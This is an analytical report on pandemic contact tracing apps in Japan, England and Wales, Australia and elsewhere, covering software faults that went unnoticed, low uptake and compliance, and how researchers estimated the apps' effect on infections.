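Japan's contact tracing app, COCOA, ran on the Google-Apple system and launched on 19 June 2020. On 28 September the health ministry released an update that stopped every Android phone from displaying alerts. It told the public about the fault on 3 February 2021, 128 days later, and released a corrected version on 18 February. According to The Jakarta Post's *Suga apologizes for glitch in Japan's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* (2021), the fault affected about a third of the nearly 25 million people who had downloaded the app.

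The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *接触確認アプリ「COCOA」の不具合の発生経緯の調査と再発防止の検討について* (2021) reviews how the fault arose, drawing on interviews with 33 officials, advisers and contractors. The investigators found that the update was meant to fix an earlier problem. In August and September, COCOA had notified users after any contact with an infected person, even one lasting three minutes. The notifications overloaded public health centres, which had to test the people who received them and found hardly any infections. The developers therefore set the app to notify users only if the risk score was above 21.

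The score came from multiplying four values: one each for the length of the encounter, the days since it happened, the signal strength and how infectious the other person was. Japan had decided not to use the last and left its setting at 0, expecting the Google-Apple system to treat that as a 7. iPhones did so, but Android phones treated it as a 1. If the other three values multiplied to 12, an iPhone calculated a score of 84 and an Android phone a score of 12. Under Japan's settings the other three could never multiply to more than 21, so no encounter could trigger an alert on Android.

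### Why the tests and complaints missed it

The developers released the update without testing the whole chain from a positive result to an alert. They had no test copies of the server or the national case database, and a fake case entered in the live system would have gone out to phones across the country. Instead, a technical adviser to the ministry read the changed code line by line and found it correct. But the difference between the phones was in Google's and Apple's software, which the adviser could not inspect. The adviser had relied on the companies' assurances that their versions behaved alike.

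The ministry judged that releasing the update untested was to some extent unavoidable, given the pressure on health centres. That judgement is generous, because the investigators also thought that developers could have fed dummy data to a few test phones. This test would probably have shown that Android phones displayed nothing, even if it did not explain why.

A proper test system was ready on 12 October. The developers then tested the whole chain, but with the threshold lowered from 21 to 1 to make alerts easier to trigger. An Android phone could therefore pass with a score too low to alert a real user. The next three updates did not directly involve alerts, so the developers skipped the full test each time. Ministry staff thought the test system was for checking Bluetooth distance measurements and did not press for anything more.

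The ministry and its contractors tended to rank faults by the number of complaints. Many people had complained about unnecessary notifications, but very few reported meeting an infected person and getting no alert. A manager assumed that most of those few had made a mistake. One official knew by about October that alerts had fallen and took this as a sign that the update was working.

A fall in the total could have meant either a successful repair or a breakdown, and a count by type of phone could have shown which. About 31% of COCOA users had Android phones. If both types received alerts equally often when the app was working, the chance that 20 alerted users in a row all had iPhones was 0.69²⁰, or about one in 1,700. Health centres and the app's support line could have collected this count by asking callers which phone they had. The app itself could not provide it because, for privacy reasons,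 it sent no technical logs until December.

### The warning on GitHub

Volunteers had written the original version of COCOA, and on 1 September the ministry published the app's code on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing software. On 25 November someone reported there that the Android version was failing to detect contacts and notify users. Staff at a subcontractor added the report to a list of issues on 4 December, but nobody assessed it.

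The lead contractor, Persol Process & Technology, thought the subcontractor was judging how serious each report was. The subcontractor had assigned the copying to staff who were not engineers, and thought its job ended with the list. Ministry officials assumed the contractors would tell them about anything important. Another subcontractor read the report at the time but dismissed it because it did not expect Android phones to behave differently from iPhones.

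The contracts made this confusion more likely. The ministry had commissioned COCOA as an addition to its contract for the case database, under which Persol was responsible for quality. But the contractors' working document gave quality management to a subcontractor. The ministry's technical adviser worked only one or two days a week, and a new adviser took over on 1 November.

In January 2021, press and social media reports of missing alerts prompted the contractors to test the app on real phones. They told the ministry on 25 January, 61 days after the GitHub report, and identified the cause two days later. The ministry's investigators found no evidence that anyone had hidden a known fault. They concluded that failing to notice it for four months was a bigger problem than the fault itself. They recommended building a full test system from the start of any such project, considering regular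 checks between updates, and giving outside reports to someone qualified to judge them.

The Digital Agency's *新型コロナウイルス接触確認アプリ（COCOA）の取組に関する総括報告書* (2023), the government's closing review of the app, reports that a specialist testing firm joined the project and the team began testing alerts before every update. When an update in November 2021 made COCOA crash on opening, officials began responding within minutes of a GitHub post about the cause. They released a corrected version for iPhones the next day and for Android the day after. Outside reports were clearly reaching the right people by then, but a crash is obvious to anyone it affects, so the episode is weak evidence that the new arrangements would have caught another silent fault.

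### The NHS threshold

The second NHS app for England and Wales launched on 24 September 2020 with its alert threshold set too high. Its developers had added a factor to the risk score for how infectious the other person probably was. They planned to lower the threshold from 900 to 180 to allow for this, but the change "did not take place at that time", as the Healthtech Blog later acknowledged. For 35 days, an encounter needed five times the intended score to trigger an alert. According to press reports, the team found the error while preparing the update of 29 October, which set the threshold at 120 to suit the new distance estimates.

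The public trials could not have revealed this mistake. They took place in August, before the developers added the infectiousness factor, so the Newham volunteers had tested a different score from the one the public got.

The phantom messages of that autumn also hid some of the missing alerts. Anyone whose encounter scored between 180 and 900 should have been told to isolate but at most saw a phantom message. From 13 October, the follow-up message saying that no action was needed also went to people who should have been told to isolate. Meanwhile, complaints about the phantom messages made the app seem too sensitive.

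The app team could have seen that something was wrong by comparing the alert count on the NHS server with the number of users reporting a positive test, but it needed an expected figure for that comparison. The two key performance targets Thompson lists measured uptake: 40% of adults downloading the app, and 40% of businesses, or about a million, creating a poster for visitors to scan. His team also sorted about 32,000 items of user feedback in the first two weeks and reviewed feedback daily, but users could not report alerts that the app had failed to send them.

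The government's announcement, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*, presented the lower threshold as a response to rising infections and did not mention the mistake disclosed in the blog post. HuffPost UK reported that the error had left thousands of people without an instruction to isolate. The true number may have been much higher. Alerts per index case rose 2.9-fold after the update, and some of that increase probably came from setting the threshold at 120 instead of the planned 180.

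### Australia's COVIDSafe

Australia launched COVIDSafe on 26 April 2020. It used Singapore's centralised BlueTrace protocol, so state health officials received the contact records and rang people themselves.

The first two versions of Australia's COVIDSafe app scanned for other phones on an iPhone only while the app was open on the screen. Apple's restrictions on background Bluetooth caused similar trouble for the first NHS app, which detected 4% of contacts on iPhones. A separate bug in COVIDSafe stopped locked iPhones from fetching new temporary codes. Each phone stored only a day or two's supply, so it could run out if its owner did not unlock it at the right time. The developers fixed this bug on 18 June, 53 days after launch.

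Officials knew about some of the app's faults early. At a Senate hearing on 6 May, the agency running the app said it was considering switching to the Google-Apple system, which would have solved the iPhone problems. About a week later, Australia's chief medical officer announced that the app was fully functional. Yet the iPhone detection rates that British officials cited in mid-June were still 25% to 50%. The government published download figures much sooner, reporting more than a million within 24 hours and about 5.7 million by mid-May. Health officials first used the app's data on 20 May because the system that gave them access was not ready at launch.

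In Australia, unlike in Britain and Japan, tracers could compare a patient's app records with the contacts the patient had named. By mid-June, the app had found nobody the tracers had missed. During an outbreak in Victoria in late June, tracers used the data more than 90 times and again found no additional contacts.

A result of zero did not prove that the app was broken. The app had reached about 23% of the population, so even perfect software could have covered only about 5% of encounters, and Australia had few cases in May and June. Low uptake, few infections and faulty detection would each have produced the same zero. It would have been more informative to count how many contacts already known to tracers appeared in the app's records. If tracers knew of 20 contacts who had the app and its records contained eight of them, the detection rate was 40%, whatever the uptake.

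In August, New South Wales reported that data from one case had led tracers to 544 more people, two of whom tested positive. Officials in New South Wales and Victoria admitted in December 2021 that they had not used the data at all that year, despite large outbreaks. A new government closed the app in August 2022, after it had cost A$21 million and identified two confirmed cases.

### Why the faults lasted

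| App | Fault | Signal that should have shown it | Who could have seen it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOA | No score on Android could pass the threshold | Only iPhone users got alerts | Health centres, the support line, or anyone testing two phones | 128 days until the public announcement |
| Second NHS app | Threshold five times too high | Too few alerts for each positive result | The app team, from server counts | 35 days until correction |
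| COVIDSafe | iPhones missed contacts and ran out of codes | Known contacts absent from the app's records | State tracers, from 20 May, or anyone testing two phones | 53 days until the last of these iPhone bugs was corrected |

Testers can detect a missing alert only if they know an exposure happened. The simplest test is to leave two phones side by side, mark the owner of one as infected on a test server, and check that the other displays an alert. In tests documented by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, staff also placed some phones too far apart, or together too briefly, to trigger an alert. These tests would have caught both the excessive notifications of August 2020 and the missing alerts that followed. Testers must use the public version's settings and repeat the test whenever any part of the system changes. COCOA depended on its own code, a notification server, the case database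 and the Google-Apple system, all of which changed on different schedules.

COCOA's developers did not understand the fault because the system software was closed, but they could have noticed it without understanding it. The person who posted on GitHub had no more access to Google's code than the developers did, and Leith and Farrell had worked out much of the Android system's behaviour by running their own tests.

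Japan's complicated contracting arrangements probably did more to prolong its app's failure than to cause it. The NHS app had a single managing director and 185 staff, including one team for quality and another for the distance algorithm, but it still launched with the wrong threshold. However, one update corrected the error once somebody noticed it. In Japan, the warning stayed for almost two months in a list that each organisation thought another was checking.

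All three governments measured success mainly by downloads. A senior Japanese official recalled that the priority was to raise downloads as fast as possible, and that COCOA ranked well below border controls, hospitals and vaccines. None of the three had published how many alerts to expect for each positive test, or what share of known contacts the app should detect. More data would not have been enough without such figures. The NHS team had the alert counts from launch day and still missed the error for five weeks.

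## Why did so few people install the apps, report results or isolate?

Even a contact tracing app that works perfectly can detect an encounter only if both people use it. If 28% of a population uses the app and people mix at random, that happens in only about 8% of encounters (0.28 × 0.28). Even then, some infected people never take a test, some who test positive do not share the result, and some who receive an alert carry on as normal.

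### Six steps, multiplied

Masel, Petrie and colleagues calculated how these losses compound in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*. Several of them had worked on tracing apps, including Singapore's and India's. They multiplied the chances of success at each of the six steps in the story of Maya and Tom. If the steps are independent, 80% success at each lowers R by the 26% worked out earlier, but 40% success at each lowers it by only 0.4%, a reduction 64 times smaller.

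The table gives a rough version for England and Wales. The figure for the last step is Dutch, and the figure for the third is an assumption, since nobody knows how many risky encounters the app recognised.

| Step | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has the app | 28% | Regular users as a share of the population |
| Tom has the app | 28% | The same |
| The app judges the encounter risky | 80% | Assumed |
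| Maya gets a positive test | 50% | The infection survey found 1.5 to 3 infections for each reported case |
| Maya shares the result | 72% | App users who tested positive in 2020 |
| Tom isolates | 40% | Dutch app users |

The product is about 0.9%. Doubling the share of people who isolate would double it, but doubling uptake to 56% would quadruple it, because uptake appears twice in the calculation. Governments therefore had a good reason to concentrate on downloads, but even at 56% uptake, the other four steps would have kept the reduction under 4%.

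This estimate assumes that people mix at random, which biases it downward because app users tend to know other app users. Suppose half the population has 50% uptake, the other half has 6%, and the two halves never meet. Average uptake is still 28%, but both people have the app in about 13% of encounters instead of 8%. The estimate also ignores delays, which biases it upward.

Uptake across the whole population is only a proxy for uptake among people likely to catch the virus. Masel and colleagues point out that during lockdowns those people were essential workers. When staying at home was optional, young adults made up a disproportionate share of cases.

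### Why the uptake figures disagree

*Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (Chen and Thio, 2021) estimated uptake in 15 countries between December 2020 and February 2021. For most of these countries, only download counts were available. The table lists some of these estimates alongside other counts, mostly from Masel and colleagues.

| Country | Chen and Thio's estimate | Another count |
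|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 65–75% | Over 90% by spring 2021 |
| New Zealand | 55–65% | 13% |
| Ireland | 45–55% | – |
| Germany | 25–35% | About 34% |
| England and Wales | 25–35% (whole UK) | 17–25% with Bluetooth contact tracing switched on |
| Australia | 25–35% | About 23% (downloads, May 2020) |
| Switzerland | 25–35% | 19% |
| Japan | – | About 20% (downloads, February 2021) |
| France | 5–15% | – |

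Download counts include people who deleted the app or never finished setting it up, and they count people again who install it on a new phone. New Zealand has the widest gap in the table. Its app began as a diary of places visited, which users filled in by scanning QR codes, and it gained Bluetooth tracing only in December 2020. The 13% probably reflects how few users had turned Bluetooth tracing on.

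The choice of population matters almost as much. At its peak, the second NHS app had contact tracing switched on in 13.9 million phones, about 23% of everyone in England and Wales or about 30% of adults. A government could truthfully quote either figure, and squaring them gives 5% of all encounters or 9% of encounters between adults. Governments also set targets for different populations. Australia aimed for 40% of the population, Singapore for at least 70%, and Britain for 80% of smartphone owners.

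Estimates of use varied even for a single app. *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the six-step paper, put regular use of the NHS app at 28%. The published version changed this to 17–25%. At those rates, both people had a working app in only 3–6% of encounters.

By any of these counts, far fewer people in Britain used the app than the Oxford team's surveys had suggested. Chen and Thio found similar gaps in many countries between what people said they would do and what they did.

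### Privacy, trust and doubts about usefulness

Privacy was the most discussed explanation. In surveys that questioned people once, 20–25% cited it as a reason for not installing an app. But people who had not got round to installing one may have given privacy as a respectable reason afterwards. According to Masel and colleagues, a study that followed the same people over time found no causal effect of privacy concerns on uptake, but did find effects of health worries and of what people around the respondents were doing.

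Trust in government predicted uptake more strongly and consistently than privacy concerns did. The two are hard to separate, because someone who distrusts the government is also likely to worry about what it will do with their data. They need different remedies, though, because a better protocol can reduce what a government can collect but does little for people who do not believe the government's description of the protocol.

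Uptake did not closely follow the split between centralised and decentralised apps, which had divided the experts. France's centralised app had one of the lowest rates, but Australia's, which began with a centralised design, reached about the same rate as Germany's decentralised app. South Africa's decentralised app reached less than 10%. Masel and colleagues suggest that decentralised designs may even have reduced trust, because they were harder to understand. People scanning a code at a restaurant door can see that it replaces writing down their name and phone number, but few could follow an explanation of daily keys and matching on the phone.

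In Australia, where states ran QR code check-ins that recorded who had been where, 61.9% of people said they always checked in, digitally or on paper, and another 26.3% said they mostly did. Masel and colleagues take this as evidence that the public would accept a less private system. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures are self-reported, and because venues and other customers put pressure on people to check in at the door, whereas nobody could see whether a customer's Bluetooth was on.

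Many people also wanted to know that an app worked before they installed it, and to be reassured afterwards that it was worth keeping. The apps did both badly, because most users never received an alert and the privacy protections slowed the gathering of evidence that the apps helped. Masel and colleagues argue that describing privacy and effectiveness as a trade-off made this worse, because people could conclude that a private app must be useless.

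They put part of the blame on Google and Apple, which left the system off until users turned it on. Phones could instead have exchanged codes by default, while still asking permission before sharing a positive result. Apple's service for finding lost devices uses Bluetooth in a similar way and is on by default. Two members of the group held shares in a company that distributed tracing apps, so they were not neutral, but their arithmetic is sound. Turning the system on by default would have raised participation at the two steps that limited the apps most. However, the public might not have accepted two companies switching on contact logging for billions of people, and a backlash could have reduced participation at the later steps.

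### Old phones and digital exclusion

Some people could not have used the apps even if they had wanted to. Chen and Thio sort the obstacles into motivation, access, skills and trust, adapting a scheme from the British government's digital inclusion strategy. An advertising campaign can motivate people, but it does not help those who have no smartphone or cannot set one up.

Some smartphones were too old to run the apps. Apple's exposure notification function at first required a version of iOS that the iPhone 6 and older models could not run. People who keep phones for many years are often older or poorer, and COVID-19 was more dangerous for both groups.

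The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised digital exclusion in its 2026 report. People who could not use the app missed its alerts and, if infected, could not warn others through it.

Singapore's government gave people without smartphones small Bluetooth tokens, about the size of a keychain fob, that exchanged codes. According to Masel and colleagues, the tokens covered 20% of the population that could not otherwise have taken part. A token needs no installation, updates or settings, so it also removes most of the skills problem.

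### What persuaded people to install

Governments mostly relied on advertising to promote the apps. Simon Munzert and colleagues tested ways to increase uptake of Germany's Corona-Warn-App, using data from survey participants' phones to measure use instead of relying on self-reports. In randomised tests, informative and motivational videos had very little effect on uptake, while even small payments raised it strongly. The result fits the surveys in which people said they would install an app but then did not. Many of them probably needed an immediate reason to install it more than they needed persuading.

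Paying people to install an app does not ensure that they will share a positive result or stay at home, and those who install it for a few euros may be less willing to do so than volunteers.

Giving the app another use was a more common incentive. In England and Wales, people could scan a venue's QR code with the NHS app instead of writing down their contact details, which led people who went out and met strangers to install it. They could also use it to order tests and receive results. Germany's app delivered test results as well, and uptake rose again when it began to store the European Union's COVID certificates. However, some people install an app for its other function and leave contact tracing off, or delete the app once they no longer need that function, as may have happened when English venues stopped having to display check-in codes in July 2021.

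Easier installation alone never raised American use to the levels of the more successful European apps. In late 2020 Google and Apple launched Exposure Notifications Express, which let American states offer the system without building their own apps. iPhone users could turn it on in the settings menu, and the companies sent messages to phones in participating states inviting people to use it.

Small communities did better at getting people to install the apps. An intensive campaign at the University of Arizona got the app onto the phones of 46% of the people who tested positive there, and a pilot of Spain's app on an island reached more than 33% of the island's population. Because people on a campus or an island mostly meet each other, the same level of uptake also covers more of their encounters than it would across a whole country.

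### Why positive users did not warn others

Most app users who tested positive were willing to share the result if the process was quick. In England and Wales, 72% agreed to warn their contacts, and Singapore's consent rate was 70–80%. In the Spanish island pilot, where health workers were not overwhelmed, the figure was 64%.

Many infected users never got the chance to report their results, because Google-Apple apps launched with a check to prevent fake reports. In many places a human tracer had to phone the infected person and read out a code to type into the app. When cases surged, tracers fell behind, and the codes came late or not at all. Tracers also had little reason to prioritize this work, since the system gave them no information about contacts.

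Washington State kept the same app but stopped relying on phone calls and instead texted people a link that worked as the code. Codes claimed rose from 1.8% to 9.6% of all reported cases. These percentages reflect both uptake and sharing, and the later one includes some people who switched the system on only after receiving the text. Even so, the fivefold rise shows that many of the earlier failures came from the procedure rather than unwillingness to share.

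Germany connected its app to more than 10,000 test providers. Users could agree at the time of the test to have the app warn their contacts as soon as a positive result arrived, so they did not have to decide just after learning that they were infected.

Nobody knows exactly why the remaining users refused. Masel and colleagues suggest that they may have distrusted the promise of anonymity, been reluctant to push friends and family into unpaid quarantine, or instinctively said no under stress. If the second reason was common, better sick pay would have led to more warnings and more people obeying them.

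### Why alerted people did not stay at home

Estimates of compliance vary widely, partly because researchers asked different questions. In Norway, 28% of people without symptoms quarantined for at least one day. In Britain, 11% of those told to quarantine did so on every recommended day. App users complied more, and in the Netherlands 40% of them quarantined. This may be because cautious people were more likely to install an app. If so, compliance among volunteers is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had the app.

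Some people did not follow milder requests either. In a Washington State survey of people who had received an alert, 40% intended to get tested and 67% intended to watch for symptoms. In a smaller group who answered a second survey, 58% said they had been tested and 84% said they had watched for symptoms. People who answer two surveys about an alert are probably more conscientious than those who ignore both, so the true rates may well have been lower.

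Some instructions were hard to follow even for willing users. Several apps launched with advice to quarantine but no end date, so people could assume that the period began when the alert arrived instead of on the day of the encounter. Others gave the date of the encounter and left users to work out when their quarantine ended.

Lack of money was a more serious obstacle. All four nations of the UK introduced self-isolation payments in 2020, and Machin's *Expert report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (2025) examined how well they worked. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026), an article about this evidence, describes financial hardship as a significant barrier to isolating. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, argued in its *Closing Submissions in Module 7* that there was almost universal agreement that support was inadequate.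 Unions have an interest in better sick pay, but the Inquiry reached a similar conclusion. According to Hits Radio, it found that insufficient financial and practical support had hindered compliance and called for reliable financial support and local support plans in a future pandemic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Tom earns £80 a day and loses seven working days during a ten-day isolation. He gives up £560 because of an alert that has roughly a 6% chance of being followed by a positive test. Replacing the wages of 1,000 people like Tom would cost the government £560,000. About 60 of them would report a positive test, so the government would pay about £9,300 for each one. Doubling the share of alerts that went to infected people would halve that cost, and a test that released uninfected contacts early would also reduce it. Paying people to isolate and improving the accuracy of alerts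 should therefore be budgeted together.

Some European countries paid people told to quarantine by a human tracer but not people told to quarantine by an app. One probable reason is that the apps were anonymous, so health authorities could not easily check a claim for payment. Masel and colleagues argue that people at equal risk should get equal treatment however the authorities found them. In England, people alerted by the app were almost as likely to be infected as those reached by tracers, which supports treating the two groups alike.

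Infected people did not always isolate either. Most apps assumed that users would stay at home after sharing a positive result, so they warned only the people those users had met before then. Masel and colleagues recommend that future apps ask users each day whether they managed to isolate and, if not, offer to warn that day's contacts.

### Singapore and compulsory use

Singapore reached 90% uptake, which voluntary apps elsewhere did not. At that level, both people in an encounter are covered about 81% of the time, compared with 8% for an app with 28% uptake.

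Masel and colleagues are too generous in describing this as a success for voluntary adoption on the grounds that uptake passed 90% before the app or token became the only way to check in at public places in May 2021. The government had required people to use the system at large events and high-risk activities since December 2020, and it announced the wider rule in April 2021. It had also promised to relax some restrictions once uptake rose from about 50% to 70%, which gave people a collective reason to join. Trust in the government was high, and the tokens reached people without phones. All of these factors operated at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise each one caused.

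Other governments were more forceful. Qatar threatened people who did not install its app with up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $55,000, and Chen and Thio estimate its uptake at 85–95%. India required its app for public and private employees and for residents of containment zones. Uptake rose steeply but still reached only 15–25% of the population that winter, because people without smartphones could not install the app.

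Countries using the Google-Apple system did not have this option, since the companies required governments to let users choose.

Singapore also connected its app to testing and to human tracers, which cut the time needed to trace contacts after a diagnosis from four days to less than two. The median infected user gave permission to upload their records within 30 minutes of receiving the result by text. But 20–30% refused permission, about the same share as in England and Wales, where using the app was voluntary.

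## Did the apps reduce infections, and how could anyone tell?

By the rough calculation for England and Wales at 28% uptake, the second NHS app lowered R by about 0.9%. That effect would not have been visible in national case counts, because lockdowns, Christmas and a new variant changed them far more. But small cuts in R compound, and about 18 rounds of infection fit between the app's launch on 24 September 2020 and the end of that year. If all rounds would otherwise have been the same size, a 0.9% cut in R would mean about 8% fewer cases over the period, a 1.5% cut about 13% fewer and a 3% cut about 24% fewer.

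The two higher percentages match what the app's evaluators found. Wymant and colleagues estimated in two ways how many cases the app averted up to 31 December, and got 284,000 and 594,000. About 1.89 million cases occurred, so the app would have cut the total by 13% or 24%.

### Counting forward from the alerts

The lower figure comes from a model that multiplies five numbers:

- the alerts sent
- the chance that an alerted person was infected, about 6%
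- the share of that person's onward infections still to come when the alert arrived
- how well alerted people quarantined
- the number of later cases each infected person would have set off

The app sent about 1.7 million alerts, and about 6% of them, or 102,000, went to people who were infected. Alerts usually arrived in time to help prevent further infections. By December, the average alert came before about 90% of the infections that a typical case causes.

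Quarantine compliance was the hardest factor to estimate, since survey figures ranged from 11% to over 80%. Wymant and colleagues assumed that 45.5% of alerted people quarantined perfectly and another 31% did so half as effectively, which is equivalent to 61% quarantining perfectly (0.455 + 0.31 × 0.5). Under these assumptions, the alerts had the same effect as about 62,000 infected people quarantining perfectly.

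The estimate of 284,000 averted cases works out at about 4.6 for each of the 62,000. An average case in the early Chinese epidemic infected only two people, so most of the estimated benefit lies in later rounds of infection that nobody could observe. The model assumes that the averted cases, had they occurred, would not have changed the course of the epidemic. But in autumn 2020 ministers were tightening restrictions where cases rose, so extra infections would probably have brought stricter rules sooner and prevented some of the later infections. The assumption therefore biases the estimate upward, while the 6% figure biases it downward because it misses unreported infections.

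### Comparing neighbouring districts

The higher figure comes from comparing case numbers in places with more and fewer app users. England and Wales have 338 local authority districts, and in the middle half of them uptake was between 24% and 32%. Uptake was higher in richer and more rural districts, so a simple comparison would mislead. Wymant and colleagues therefore compared each district only with neighbouring districts that had a similar number of cases per head before the launch. They also adjusted for how rural, rich and poor each district was.

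Each extra percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3% fewer cases. If one district had 25% uptake and its matched neighbour 30%, the second would have about 11% fewer cases (e^(−0.023 × 5) = 0.89). To estimate the app's national effect, the researchers calculated how many cases each district would have had at 15% uptake, assuming the app did nothing below that level.

| | Model based on alerts | Matched neighbours |
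|---|---|---|
| Cases averted | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) |
| Deaths averted | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| Fewer cases per extra point of uptake | 0.8% (0.4–1.1%) | 2.3% (1.5–3.0%) |
| The same, October only | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| The same, November and December | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The ranges in the first column show how the estimates change when the model's assumptions vary, and those in the second are 95% confidence intervals. Neither accounts for the possibility that the method itself is wrong.

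### Would those districts have done better anyway?

People who install a tracing app may also be more careful about masks and distancing, so a district with many users could have fewer cases even if the app did nothing.

Wymant and colleagues tested for this by looking at cases before the launch, which the app could not have affected. Those case numbers were associated with later uptake, but the association disappeared when they sorted districts into fifths by pre-launch cases and compared only within each fifth. They tried no other number of groups, to avoid choosing the one that gave the most favorable result.

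This is a good check, but it covers only the period before the launch. Two districts that looked alike in September could have diverged during the November lockdown, for instance because more people in one could work from home.

Other ways of matching English areas gave larger effects, with 2.8% to 4.4% fewer cases for each extra point of uptake. Adjusting for the quality of manual tracing lowered the top figure to 3.7%, with an interval from 0.3% to 7%. One of these analyses found about 1% more cases per point in October, the opposite of the expected effect. The app's threshold was five times too high that month, so any real benefit was small and noise could easily hide it.

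Kendall and colleagues see the correction of that threshold as an accidental experiment, because the estimated effect grew with the number of alerts. But the modelled effect would have grown anyway, since the model calculates averted cases from the number of alerts. The 2.4-fold rise in the comparison of neighbours is more persuasive, but it rests on the very uncertain October estimate and coincided with a national lockdown and the more infectious Alpha variant.

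The evaluators were not independent of the app, which several of them had built or advised on. In the UK, the health department ran the app, controlled the data and led the publicity for the findings. The evaluators published their code, but outsiders had to apply for the detailed data.

Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies between their two estimates. Any remaining differences between districts would make the estimate from comparing neighbours too high. The model's estimate would be too low if users kept their distance from others to avoid an alert, since it counts only what people did after receiving one. The lower half of the range seems easier to defend, because hidden differences between places are common and nobody has measured the distancing effect. An effect of zero is hard to reconcile with either method, because the alerts reached infected people early and at least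 some of them stayed at home.

### The first year

For the app's first year, Kendall and colleagues estimated that its alerts averted about 1 million cases (450,000–1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000–60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600–13,000). They used only the model. People travelled more between districts from spring 2021, and immunity by then differed from place to place, so they could not repeat the comparison of neighbouring districts.

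The model assumed that an alert led the average user to cut risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021 and by 40% once the Delta variant had taken over. It did not attribute to the app anything users did after they learned of their infection in another way, such as by developing symptoms.

The number of lives saved depended heavily on timing. The researchers put the death rate among reported cases at 1.9% during the Alpha wave and 0.2% during the Delta wave, so preventing 1,000 cases saved about 19 lives during Alpha and two during Delta. Kendall puts the lives saved in January and February 2021 alone at around 4,000. These figures assume that the people spared infection were as likely to die as the average case. That is doubtful for short chains of infection, because they would have stayed mostly among app users, and few of the oldest people had the app.

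The app sent 7 million alerts that year, or about seven for each case averted and 730 for each death averted. Whether the alerts were worthwhile depends on how many recipients stayed at home and what they lost by doing so. Kendall and colleagues warn that their estimates are hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis, because they assume every other policy would have been the same without the app. If more cases would have led to an earlier or longer lockdown, the app's benefit was partly less time in lockdown, as well as fewer deaths.

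### The Isle of Wight

The first NHS app also appeared to succeed. In *Epidemiological changes on the Isle of Wight*, Kendall, Milsom and colleagues (2020) used hospital test data to estimate R in 150 English areas before and after the island's test-and-trace programme launched on 5 May 2020. The island's R fell from 1.3, the third highest in England, to 0.5, the twelfth lowest.

An unusually high R in one area often falls back towards the average by itself. To allow for this, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other areas whose R had followed a similar path before the launch. One version was 71% East Riding of Yorkshire, 28% Doncaster and 1% Sandwell. The island did better than its mixture for most of the following weeks, but the difference was statistically significant only from 15 to 26 May. With a second mixture, which also matched age and ethnicity, it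 was significant on only four days. By mid-June the island had only one new infection every five to ten days, too few for a reliable estimate of R.

Even if the fall was real, the app may have had little to do with it. The launch came with wider testing, manual tracing, a large advertising campaign and a letter to every islander. Between 6 and 28 May, manual tracers asked 163 people to isolate, while the app sent 1,188 alerts after 1,524 users reported symptoms. Those alerts gave advice on reducing transmission but did not tell anyone to isolate. A later version of the same app detected only 4% of contacts on iPhones.

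The researchers said they could not separate the app's effect from the rest of the programme. One useful figure would have been the share of people who were already in quarantine when they tested positive, since a high share would mean tracing was reaching infected people before testing did. The researchers could not establish whether anyone was collecting this figure.

### Fake outbreaks on La Gomera

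Spain tested its app, Radar COVID, by simulating infections in a town of about 10,000 people on La Gomera, in the Canary Islands, where there was very little real virus. *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing* (Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers promoted the app in summer 2020 and then staged four outbreaks. They gave 349 people a code, as if those people had tested positive, and counted the alerts that followed.

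Of those 349 people, 61% entered the code. The organisers also gave codes to 43 people infected in the second round of the simulation, and 88% of them entered theirs. Almost everyone who entered a code did so within a day. Between 23% and 39% of the contacts, depending on the survey, were strangers whom a human tracer would probably have missed.

At first each code led to only about 1.5 alerts. After the team recalibrated the Bluetooth settings on 15 July, the figure rose to 6.3, about twice the number of contacts Spanish tracers typically found by hand. The invented cases exposed the app's poor settings before its national release, and two months before England's second app launched with a similar fault.

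The experiment had no comparison town and no real virus, so it could not show whether the app prevented infections. Nobody recorded the true distances between people either. The researchers were reassured that 6.3 was close to the number of daily contacts people report in surveys, but an app can flag the right number of people and still pick the wrong ones, as some of the Dublin results suggest. Only about 10% of alerted people phoned the health service as requested, but they knew the outbreak was fake, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done in a real one.

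### Other countries

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Wymant and colleagues cite early research on Switzerland's app as a sign that such systems work technically, which is easier to show than a fall in infections. In a simulation of Washington State, 15% uptake cut infections by about 8%. Australia's app identified two confirmed cases in more than two years.

The Oxford Martin School says its white paper found that the apps had no measurable impact in some countries where uptake was low, but large effects in countries where uptake was very high. "No measurable impact" could mean that an app did nothing, that it helped too little to detect, or that it sent back too little data to tell. Because both people in a contact need the app for it to work, the British estimates are a poor guide to what less popular apps achieved.

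### What the privacy protections hid

Kendall blames much of the uncertainty in the British estimates on the app's privacy protections. Researchers could not link a phone's anonymous reports from one day to the next. They also could not tell how many alerted users human tracers had called, so they could not be sure how many infections the app prevented that tracers would have missed.

Researchers on La Gomera had similar trouble. More than 61,000 people downloaded the app during the experiment, but the app stores did not show where they lived, so the researchers had to estimate local uptake from promoters' records and other indirect evidence. They also knew only the average number of alerts per code, 6.3, which could mean that most people had about six contacts, or that a few had dozens and most had hardly any.

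A central server would have filled some of these gaps, but not the largest ones. It would not have shown whether Tom stayed at home after his alert, and the share of people who did was one of the most uncertain numbers in the model. The first NHS app was centralised, and its pilot was harder to evaluate than the second app's national launch. More data about users also cannot show what would have happened without the app. For that, researchers need to compare users with similar people or places that did not have it.

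### The trial nobody ran

Wymant and colleagues say their main limitation is that no experiment had made uptake differ between places. The likely reasons are that the second wave had begun, officials would have had to explain why some areas were going without, and an app is less useful when people in the next town don't have it. But a staged release was possible, since the first app had gone to one island and the second to Newham before the national launch. Officials had chosen those places deliberately, whereas choosing them at random would have given a fair comparison.

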